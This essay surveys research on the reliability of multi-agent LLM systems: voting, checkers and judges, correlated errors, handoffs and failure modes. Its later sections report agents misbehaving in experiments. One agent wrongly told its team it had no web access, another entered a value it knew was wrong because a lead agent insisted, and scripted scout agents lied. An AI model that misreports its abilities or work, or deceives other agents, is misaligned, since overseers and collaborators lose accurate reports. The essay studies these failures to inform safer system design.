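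The average move was still easy. The failures came from a few hard moves that the model got wrong more than half the time. On those moves, adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. In most of these cases the model chose the right piece to move but wrote the new board incorrectly, typically by leaving one piece out of a long row of red ones.

Pushkin and Abbé handled the hard moves by giving agents slightly more to do. Their system first asks for several independent answers for a single move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before, and keeps only the replies that match the moves already made. It then uses these replies to vote on the disputed move. A model that gets a move wrong when it comes first often gets it right as part of a longer sequence. With this method,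 o4-mini solved every puzzle with 11 pieces a side, 56% with 12 and 76% with 13, using four to five times as many tokens as simple voting.

Longer sequences may not have been the only fix. The program in the Towers of Hanoi experiment rejected any position with a missing disk, and a similar program could reject a board with a missing piece. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspicious replies helps much when a model is confidently wrong. But in this puzzle, the most common errors break a rule that a program can check by counting, and the model sometimes gives the right board.

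Voting is harder on business documents because equivalent answers vary in wording. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies step voting to invoices, customer support tickets and contracts. Its system collects five answers to each step from several models and groups those with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the largest group has less than 60% of the votes, the system collects more answers, up to 13. A language model then picks the best answer from the winning group. This makes voting possible on ordinary text, but two invoice totals that differ by one digit may be similar enough to be grouped together, and then the vote does not choose between them.

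Patel and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent software, report 3.4 errors per million actions. That figure deserves little weight because their account of the experiments doesn't include the number of test cases, and confirming such a low rate would take at least a million checked actions. They also report a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different model families. With that correlation, and with each model wrong 5% of the time, their formula for correlated errors allows about 4,000 errors per million.

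### Checkers that judge an answer

When answers are hard to compare, a checker has to judge them. An orchestrator can do this when it inspects its workers' results. In the earlier chain of five agents, each right 95% of the time, a checker that caught and repaired 80% of errors would raise the chain's success rate from 77% to about 95%, the same gain as from self-correction at that rate.

This assumes that the checker raises no false alarms. Suppose an agent is right with probability p, and the checker repairs a fraction r of wrong outputs but ruins a fraction d of right ones. The step then succeeds with probability p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r, which is better than p only if d is less than r(1 − p)/p, or 4.2% in this chain. A checker that ruins 2% of right outputs still raises the chain's success rate to 86%, but one that ruins 5% lowers it to 74%. The limit falls as agents improve, because they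 leave fewer errors to repair and more right answers to ruin. If each agent is right 99% of the time, the same checker has to ruin less than 0.8% of right outputs.

False alarms do less harm if the agent starts again after a rejection. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measured a checker on 229 retail tasks, of which agents had completed 92 correctly. The checker rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the right ones, so 58% of the results it accepted were right, compared with 40% before checking. If a checker with these rates reviewed each agent's output in the five-agent chain, and every rejection led to a new attempt with the same chance of success, the chain would succeed 88.5% of the time and need about a quarter more attempts.

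*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that running the same checker repeatedly may add very little. Suppose a checker misses one error in five. If each check has an independent 20% chance of missing any given error, three checks miss only 0.8% of errors. But if there are five equally common kinds of error, and the checker always catches four and never the fifth, three checks still miss 20%.

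Measured error rates for reviewing models are often much higher than the chain could tolerate. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a language model judging answers to mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Another model, tested with deliberately corrupted answers, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

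The damage from a false rejection depends on how the agent responds. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) followed each rejection to its outcome. A mid-range reviewer from a different model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and turned no right answers wrong. A model reviewing its own work caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of its own right answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Every time the agent acted on a false rejection, it ended up with a wrong answer, and the other false rejections were harmless only because the agent ignored them. The weakest reviewer doubled token use and changed none of the 100 final answers.

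Catching an error is also easier than repairing it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), another survey, describes a comparison of how well three older models corrected their own errors without outside feedback. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the most accurate of the three corrected 16.7%. Rates like these would raise the five-agent chain from 77% to between 81% and 83%, well short of the 95% in the example.

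Reviewers can do much better when they have to produce concrete evidence of a fault. In *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (2026), agents write logical rules describing how a computer network behaves, and a critic looks for counterexamples. The critic caught 48 of 50 deliberately wrong rules. The finished set of rules gave the correct answer in 97.4% of held-out test cases, compared with 41% when the system ran without the critic. The results are preliminary and come from one system, but they are good evidence that a reviewer can limit errors when the work is formal enough to be refuted. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using agents for economic theory, cautions that a claim may survive a reviewer's attacks because the reviewer and the agent that made the claim both accept the same false lemma.

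Test programs apply the same rule every time, but the rule may be wrong. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checks in six collections of agent tasks by running sample answers through them. In one collection, where a program grades each task, the checks for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. For example, a program for grading lists of genes did not penalize genes that did not belong. Another collection used a single model as judge, and on 72 of its 500 tasks the verdict changed when the model graded the same answer again.

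### Agents that revise after reading each other's reasoning

When agents vote, they answer separately. They can also debate, reading one another's reasoning and revising their answers, but this is harder to analyse. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a mathematical theory that can account for Meyerson and colleagues' combination of small steps and repeated answers. The theory leaves out debate because a message can be persuasive but wrong.

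*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) tested such an exchange between two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, on 266 multiple-choice questions in three technical subjects. Each model answered alone, then read the other's reasoning alongside its own and answered again. The table shows how many wrong answers each model corrected and how many right answers it abandoned.

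| Subject | Model | Right at first | Corrected | Abandoned | Right after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (58 questions) | Phi-3 | 35 | 20 | 1 | 54 |
| | Gemma-2 | 51 | 5 | 2 | 54 |
| Machine learning (110 questions) | Phi-3 | 104 | 6 | 2 | 108 |
| | Gemma-2 | 105 | 4 | 2 | 107 |
| Networking (98 questions) | Phi-3 | 82 | 11 | 3 | 90 |
| | Gemma-2 | 89 | 5 | 6 | 88 |

Phi-3 corrected 37 of its 45 wrong answers, or 82%, and abandoned only 6 of its 221 right ones. This is close to the 80% repair rate in the five-agent example, but Phi-3 had a more accurate partner to learn from. Gemma-2 gained much less, correcting 14 wrong answers and abandoning 10 right ones. On networking, it lost one more answer than it gained, which could easily be chance. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (2026) also found that agents that cross-examined one another sometimes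 recovered a right answer that only a minority had given, and sometimes abandoned a right one.

The gain is even smaller when compared with simply using the better model alone. Gemma-2 got 245 questions right before the exchange, and the best result afterwards was Phi-3's 252. Sakib and Das also had another small model, Llama 3.2, choose the final answer after reading both revised answers and the original reasoning. It got 250 right, two fewer than Phi-3 after the exchange. On the networking questions it got 87 right, two fewer than Gemma-2 alone.

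## Mistakes that agents share

A second agent helps only on cases that the first gets wrong and the second gets right. If five agents are each wrong on the same 5% of cases, a majority vote among them is also wrong on that 5%. Most systems fall between this extreme and full independence. Agents' errors are correlated when they occur on the same cases more often than they would if the agents erred independently.

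Agents can share a mistake without communicating. Even if five replies from one model don't affect each other, a question that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again. In the earlier bus example, most replies left out the battery, so voting lowered the chance of a correct price from 40% for a single reply to 23% for a vote with a lead of three.

One step like this limits a whole chain. Suppose a model gets each of 99 steps right 99.9% of the time, and a hundredth step right 40% of the time. With voting, the chain would succeed only 23% of the time, compared with 36% without it, because voting makes the 99 easy steps almost perfect but makes the hard one worse. A designer who put the model's average accuracy of 99.3% into the voting formula would expect about one failed run in 29,000.

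### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's output. Engineers hope that people working separately will make different mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran them all on a million more.

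Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two tests.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases when a computer rounds. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees or 180 degrees, but not both. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes one-off slips and leaves shared misconceptions behind. They did not blame the specification, which they had revised after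 problems in an earlier experiment. If testing does leave shared misconceptions behind, the errors that remain after a good checker will be more correlated than the original errors.

The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, not that the method is useless. Some of the method's supporters objected anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had misdescribed their work.

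Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages, using the original specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the two experiments by counting the tests, out of a million, on which at least two versions failed.

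| Authors and language | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but still far more often than chance would explain. The nearly equal totals suggest that the agents misunderstood the same cases whichever language they wrote in. Groups of programs were still more reliable on average than single programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that research on AI-written code has mostly measured its correctness, quality and variety. None of these measures shows whether programs fail independently, since two programs that look quite different can contain the same misconception.

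### How often different models agree on a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared mistakes. It covers multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

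More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether models came from the same company. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 percentage points more often, while models from the same company agreed 2.2 points more often. On the HuggingFace data, company and underlying architecture mattered more than accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

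Some of this agreement comes from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in one collection that all 37 models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, partly because the test itself was flawed. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even people answering carefully and independently would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessers would.

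In a team with many members, how often they are all wrong matters most. Chen (2026) measured this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* for pools of up to 67 models. On a set of mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of questions. On a set of hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same 7.9%. Voting can't produce a right answer to those questions because no model gave one. These percentages represent only 17 mathematics problems and 5 programming problems, so the true rates could be quite different.

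Chen's model of shared failure helps explain why adding agents stops reducing errors. Suppose all models fail on the same 1% of questions, and each errs independently on 4% of the rest. A single model is then wrong on about 5% of questions. Three models are all wrong on 1.006%, and adding more models cannot bring this below 1%. If each model instead erred on 5% of questions with full independence, three models would all be wrong on only 0.0125%. If each of 20 steps in a chain has this 1% floor, the chain can succeed at most 82% of the time, however many agents vote at each step.

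Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share. On 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, there were 10 questions that no model got right. In a large pool, some model will usually pick the right option, even if only by guessing. The open-ended result is a better guide to how agents will perform, because they mostly work without a list of options.

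### Checkers with the same blind spots

An agent and its checker can also share mistakes, and then the checker approves exactly the outputs it should stop. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the simple case in which two models judge the same claims. If p₁ and p₂ are their chances of accepting a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, both accept it with probability

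p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 2.5%. The most it can be is 5%, when the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts. Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 would lower the rate from 2.5% to 1.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 but making the weaker model as accurate as the better one would lower it to 1.7%. A designer choosing a checker therefore has to consider its accuracy as well as how much its errors differ from the agent's.

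Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Disagreement with a second model exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. A checker that caught and repaired 40% of errors in the earlier five-agent chain, with no false alarms, would raise the chain's success rate from 77% to 86%. Catching and repairing 80%, as assumed earlier, would raise it to 95%.

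Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model gave weaker models too much credit because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also marked better models down for correctly answering questions that it had got wrong. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in judges that graded written answers. One Qwen model scored a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

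A panel of judges offers less protection than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli estimated the panel's number of independent votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

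All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. The panel was wrong on 9% of the items on which it was unanimous. The judges would probably do better on questions with clear answers, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and counted as correct whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. But the panel was also worth about two votes in a separate test, in which judges chose the better of two responses.

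### The same choice, many times over

Agents can also make the same choices when there is no right answer. Anthropic reported several cases in August 2026. When 30 agents built on the same model began work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their separate branches of the code. In another experiment, agents had to work together while each made something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by following simulated light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

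A duplicated name does little harm by itself. Repeated choices become dangerous when they use up something that all the agents need, as when agents in another Anthropic experiment flooded a shared job queue, or when they expose all the agents to the same risk. Thirty agents that make the same bad bet can bring down the system, even if an isolated agent making that bet would lose only its own work. Separate workspaces don't prevent this, because agents can make the same choice without influencing one another. These are selected observations from experiments with very similar agents, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and run on different models.

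### Making agents err differently

Using models from several companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. Kohli's panel already included seven model families. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

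Variety can also bring in weaker models that outvote a strong one. Chen tried all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, and on average a majority vote did worse than the group's best member, by 10 percentage points on the harder test. However, three models of about equal ability beat three samples from the single best model by about 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for repeated samples from one model. On a set of mathematics problems where the correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, the advantage fell to 2.0 points and could have been chance.

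Mixing models under an orchestrator lowered scores more clearly in a preliminary experiment from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of team structures. The teams answered questions by searching many web pages. Seven mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model. Six of them combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so some loss was to be expected, and they lost 11.3 points on average. The seventh, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 workers, lost the most, 20 points, although both models were strong. The paper gives two different scores for the all-strong Claude team, and using the lower one would reduce the average loss to 9.4 points. With each company's models, the team did better when the weaker model directed the stronger one than the reverse. Six mixed teams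 that debated without an orchestrator gained 2.0 points on average, mostly because of their stronger members.

Rewording the prompt looks even less promising. Kohli tried three versions of the instructions and two settings for the randomness of replies, and the panel was always worth between about 2.0 and 2.5 votes. The tests seem to have changed the instructions for the whole panel at once, so they don't rule out some benefit from giving each judge different wording. But new wording gives an agent no new facts. If a manufacturer's page lists the battery price in a footnote, an agent that reads only the main table will miss it however the prompt is worded.

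Giving agents different information addresses that problem directly. A second researcher could work from the invoices of a city that has already bought the buses, where the battery would appear as a separate line. Knight and Leveson describe an older project that applied the idea to specifications. Its engineers wrote two independently and compared them using mathematical methods before programming began. There is less evidence about how much this reduces shared errors. Shape of Code knew of no published study of whether a common specification causes common mistakes. Anthropic compared a group of 45 agents, which chose where to look for security flaws, with separate agents that were assigned places to search. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, with 12 in common. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but those 12 were more than half of what the separate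 agents found, and the group used about four times as much computation.

Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement can catch errors that every model shares, if someone can state the rule. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a program can detect this without knowing the right answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, depending on the data. It missed cases in which both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

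People are another source of different errors, though they share mistakes too. On Kohli's three sets of sentences, the people's votes counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models' votes. A test program is less independent if a model wrote it. The coding agents in the repeated missile experiment misunderstood many of the same cases, and an agent that writes both a program and its tests may repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

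## What is lost when agents hand over work

Some errors arise only because several agents share the work. A single agent writing a bus report could go back to a footnote about the battery. But an analyst agent working only from a researcher agent's notes cannot use that footnote if the notes leave it out, however good its analysis is.

Information theory makes this exact with a result called the data processing inequality. Let X be the web pages, Y the researcher's notes, and Z the table that the analyst makes from the notes alone. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which reading Y reduces a reader's uncertainty about X. The inequality is

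I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

In words, a table made from the notes cannot hold more about the web pages than the notes did, however cleverly the analyst reasons.

Suppose the battery is equally likely to be included in the price or sold separately, so the answer contains one bit of information. If the notes are right about it 90% of the time, they contain 0.53 bits. If the analyst then copies the answer into the table with the same reliability, the table is right 82% of the time (including when a copying mistake reverses an error in the notes) and contains 0.32 bits. If the notes don't mention the battery, neither they nor the table contain any information about it.

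The inequality applies only if the notes are the analyst's sole source of information about the pages. The analyst has another source if it can open the pages, send a question back to the researcher, or draw on something it learned in training, such as the fact that manufacturers often sell batteries separately. Knowledge from training is how later agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains could correct claims about familiar subjects.

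The inequality also limits only the information a text contains, so a reader may still get more from notes than from the full source. Models often do worse as their input grows, and Sinha and colleagues found this even when the earlier text contained no mistakes. Suppose an analyst would notice the footnote 80% of the time in sixty pages of source material, but 97% of the time in one page of notes. If the notes keep the footnote 90% of the time, the analyst notices it about 87% of the time, which is better than reading the source. The notes would stop helping if they kept the footnote less than about 82% of the time. The break-even condition for handoffs describes the same trade-off.

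### Which omissions matter

A good summary leaves out a great deal, and *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an exact condition for when the omissions do harm. An agent can always act correctly if at least one action is correct in every situation that fits what it has read. If there is no such action, no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right choice. When k situations look the same and each needs a different action, the best success rate any agent can guarantee is 1/k.

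A narrow role can turn an otherwise harmless omission into an error. If the notes don't mention the battery, the analyst can't distinguish between two situations that need different totals. It could safely give both totals or ask the researcher. But if its instructions require a single figure and allow no questions, any figure it gives could be wrong.

Heng tested the condition with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In each of 40 tasks, the model read a log of 60 events in which three teams made, reversed and reapplied changes to a shared setting. It then had to name the version in force, and it got all 40 right. Heng then hid the last event, which left three answers that fitted the log equally well. The model got between 12 and 17 right, depending on its reasoning effort. Splitting the job between a planner and a verifier gave 13 right answers, as did a majority vote over five samples, which was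 run on 39 tasks. Adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40.

A companion study repeated the test on 80 new tasks with two of Anthropic's models. With the last event hidden, Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most six right, fewer than the 27 expected from guessing. In 76 tasks it named the version in force before the hidden event, as though that event had changed nothing. An analyst makes the same kind of assumption when it takes a price as complete because the notes mention no extras.

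### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known survey of how teams of agents fail, covers much more than lost information. It sorts the failures found in more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 modes in three groups. Three experts labelled 15 of the traces, with an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A language model, whose agreement with the experts was 0.77, then labelled the full set.

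| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | A user asks for a chess game that accepts standard chess notation, and the agents build one that accepts board coordinates. |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent reads that the username must be a phone number, doesn't tell its supervisor, and logs in with the email address it was given. |
| Verification | 23.5% | A checker confirms that a chess program compiles, but not that it follows the rules of chess. |

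Many of these failures could also happen to an agent working alone. The most common mode, at 15.7%, is repeating a completed step. Even in the misalignment group, the most common mode, at 13.2%, is an agent whose actions don't match its own reasoning. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, the two modes that most clearly need a second agent, together make up less than 3% of the failures. The true share may be higher, because an omitted fact is easy to overlook in a trace.

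Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined the misalignment group more closely. They set aside 258 traces in which the agent's only partner was a program that ran its code, since such a partner has no beliefs or intentions to misjudge. Of 242 others, they could clearly restate only 39 as cases of one agent misjudging what another knew, needed or intended. In one, a supervisor worked with account passwords when its partner agent needed an access token. They kept only cases that they could turn into a question with a clear answer, so 39 may be an undercount. Even so, "misalignment between agents" seems a misleading name for much of the group.

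Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair one of the frameworks, ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. It initially completed 25.0% of a set of programming tasks. Clearer instructions for each role raised this to 34.4%. Changing the team structure, so that work went back for revision until a senior agent approved it, raised it to 40.6%, which still left most tasks failing. These rates would fit 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32, so the larger gain would amount to only five programs. The 14 failure modes give a designer little help in choosing a repair in advance because, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, nobody can tell from a system's design which of them it is most likely to show.

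### Newer models with private information

The models in those traces came out between 2023 and 2025 and included GPT-4o and CodeLlama. Stronger models might ask better questions and pass on more of what they know. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had its own documents, tools and passwords, which the others could not see. It could find the other agents in a directory and reach them only by message. In some scenarios the agents represented rivals, such as a buyer and a seller. In others, such as preparing legal documents, they shared a goal, as narrow agents in one system do.

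Even with a common goal, the lead agent often contacted nobody. Whether it did depended mainly on whether the task named the documents its colleagues held. In an antitrust case, the lead agent listed an expert report and a file of sales data as "not provided", although two agents in its directory had them and it had asked neither. In a zoning case, the only other agent had the missing text. The lead agent reported a gap in the materials, and its memo still scored 0.91 out of 1. The graders assessed the finished document, and a long, careful document could score well without the missing facts.

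Facts also went missing after an agent had asked for them. In one sales case, the coordinator asked for and received a legal specialist's decision on a discount, which included a 7% limit on price rises at renewal. The coordinator never passed the decision to the agent in charge of the customer record, so the record was wrong. Lead agents also filed their work while colleagues were still preparing replies, and did so more often in larger teams.

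Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one scenario, only one agent could reach the web. The sandbox had blocked its usual browsing tool, so it told the others that it had no access, without trying a command that would have worked. The team failed. When a different agent had the same access, it used the command and found the answer. A narrow agent can therefore also misreport its own abilities at a handoff, and the recipient has little reason to doubt the report.

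Seven of the 20 failure modes in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list. The two studies can't be used to tell whether newer models fail less often, because the later one covers different tasks and uses scenarios built to expose failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues also relied partly on automatic labelling, and they make claims about which failures occur, not how common each one is.

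Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed debates to examine what happens to information after it reaches other agents. The agents were open-weight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, not frontier models, and in each debate they argued over one question instead of dividing a task.

In 94.9% of the failed debates, the agents failed to recover from an error, but that is almost by definition true of a debate that ends with a wrong answer. In a comparison with 500 successful debates, reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and they held on to a wrong view of the question in 60% versus 8%. Correct minorities changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and lost to the majority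 in 13.5%. A handoff can therefore fail even when the other agents receive the right fact, because they also have to act on it.

### Three plans that agree in pairs

Agents can exchange everything relevant, follow their instructions correctly, and still produce a result that cannot work. Suppose three agents are planning the council's switch to electric buses. One schedules the building work at the depot, another the delivery of the buses, and the third the drivers' training. Each job can take place in spring or autumn, and each pair of agents agrees on one rule:

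- The buses must arrive in the season of the depot work, because the new chargers are there.
- Training must take place in the season when the buses arrive, because the drivers practise on them.
- Training and the depot work must take place in different seasons, because both need the yard.

Every rule is reasonable, and any two of them leave a plan that works.

| Rules applied | Depot work | Delivery | Training |
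|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Spring | Spring | Spring |
| First and third | Spring | Spring | Autumn |
| Second and third | Autumn | Spring | Spring |
| All three | No possible plan | | |

The first two rules put all three jobs in the same season, which the third rule forbids. The agents can miss this if each pair only compares which seasons are still possible. Spring and autumn are both possible in every comparison, so every pair agrees. If each agent had to choose one season before comparing, at least one pair would find its rule broken.

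Heng, whose paper uses an abstract version of this puzzle, explains when checks between pairs are enough. Two agents are linked if their plans overlap. If the links form no loop, and each linked pair agrees on what its plans allow, then a plan that suits everyone exists. A simple pipeline has no loop, and neither does a team in which every agent settles its plans only with an orchestrator that holds all the shared decisions. The three bus planners do form a loop. Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed group size there is a longer loop whose contradiction appears only when someone combines all the rules.

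A loop can also expose a mistake that looks harmless at each handoff. In another of Heng's examples, a design agent records the length of a steel beam as 1,000 millimetres. A fabrication agent converts it to inches, dividing by 25 instead of 25.4, and gets 40. A cost agent correctly converts 40 inches back to metres and gets 1.016 metres instead of the original 1 metre. Each figure looks plausible, but comparing the last with the first shows that something went wrong.

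Heng also looked for such contradictions in the work of real agents, which merged catalogues of concepts by deciding which entries in different catalogues meant the same thing. When each agent saw a separate part of the material, 9 of 40 merges joined two different concepts through a chain of links that each looked correct. Checks between pairs caught none of these errors. An agent that saw all the material made none of them, so the errors came from dividing it. A check across the whole network removed all nine, but its repairs made the links less accurate overall.

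Heng works for a company, Tote AI, and ran these tests on a small scale, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere. But the bus planners' three rules are logically incompatible, so even with better individual agents, someone would still have to look at all three together and change one.

### When to believe the odd one out

Handoffs also force agents to decide whom to believe. Anthropic reported two experiments in August 2026 that tested this from opposite sides.

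In the first, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job or two properties. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these private facts showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Across 400 trials for each model, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted by majority for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

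Most of the models therefore did worse as a group than a coin toss, although counting tied votes as failures lowered their scores somewhat. The group had all the information it needed, so the data processing inequality does not explain the result. The agents lost information during the discussion. In similar experiments with people, groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members tend to keep private facts to themselves or drop them once the others seem to agree.

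In the second experiment, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it could not see, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the situation, such as the speed of a route, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. Because the reports partly overlapped, the lies eventually contradicted what honest scouts had said. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller Claude models, fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better.

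One liar among four scouts is a fairly mild test. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on the experiments, argues that they should independently vary the number of sources and the share of them that collude. If two scouts told the same lie, it would be much harder to catch, because the listener could no longer rely on the majority.

Instructing agents to trust one another more would help the groups and harm the listeners. Suppose an agent acts on 30% of the lone reports that contradict the others, whether or not they are true. It then ignores 70% of the true ones and believes 30% of the false ones. Raising the rate to 70% means it ignores only 30% of the true reports but believes 70% of the false ones. No single rate is good for both, so the agent has to treat some lone reports differently from others.

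How much other agents' disagreement or silence counts against a report depends partly on whether they were in a position to know. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a scout who contradicted two others about the same route deserved suspicion. In the groups of four, nobody else could have known an agent's private fact, so the others' silence was no evidence against it. Narrow roles can make this easier to judge. If only the researcher has web access, the orchestrator has no reason to doubt a footnote just because the other three agents don't know about it. But without web access, nobody else can expose a footnote that the researcher invented.

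Anthropic compares this with human institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but can protect a lone witness. People also have reputations that they can damage by lying. The agents in these experiments had nothing similar, and a narrow agent that starts each job with a fresh context does not remember who misled it last time.

### Remedies

Replacing free text with structured messages can make missing facts easier to notice. If the form for a bus price has a box for the battery, a blank box at least shows that the answer is missing. But there is little evidence yet that structure alone does much. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced a standard protocol for messages between agents with a plain relay, results did not change systematically. They recommend adding fields for where a claim came from and what the sender can do, but they did not test them.

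A form can also contain the wrong answer. In one of their security scenarios, an analyst agent correctly identified the compromised computer in the text of its report, but entered a different one in the field for the computer the team had isolated, because the lead agent had insisted on it. Structure works better when a program tests what the agents enter. In another scenario, a program compared values from a newly trained model with the values they should have matched, found a difference of 13.77, and rejected the model. The agent responsible submitted new versions, two rounds of testing found no difference, and the release went ahead.

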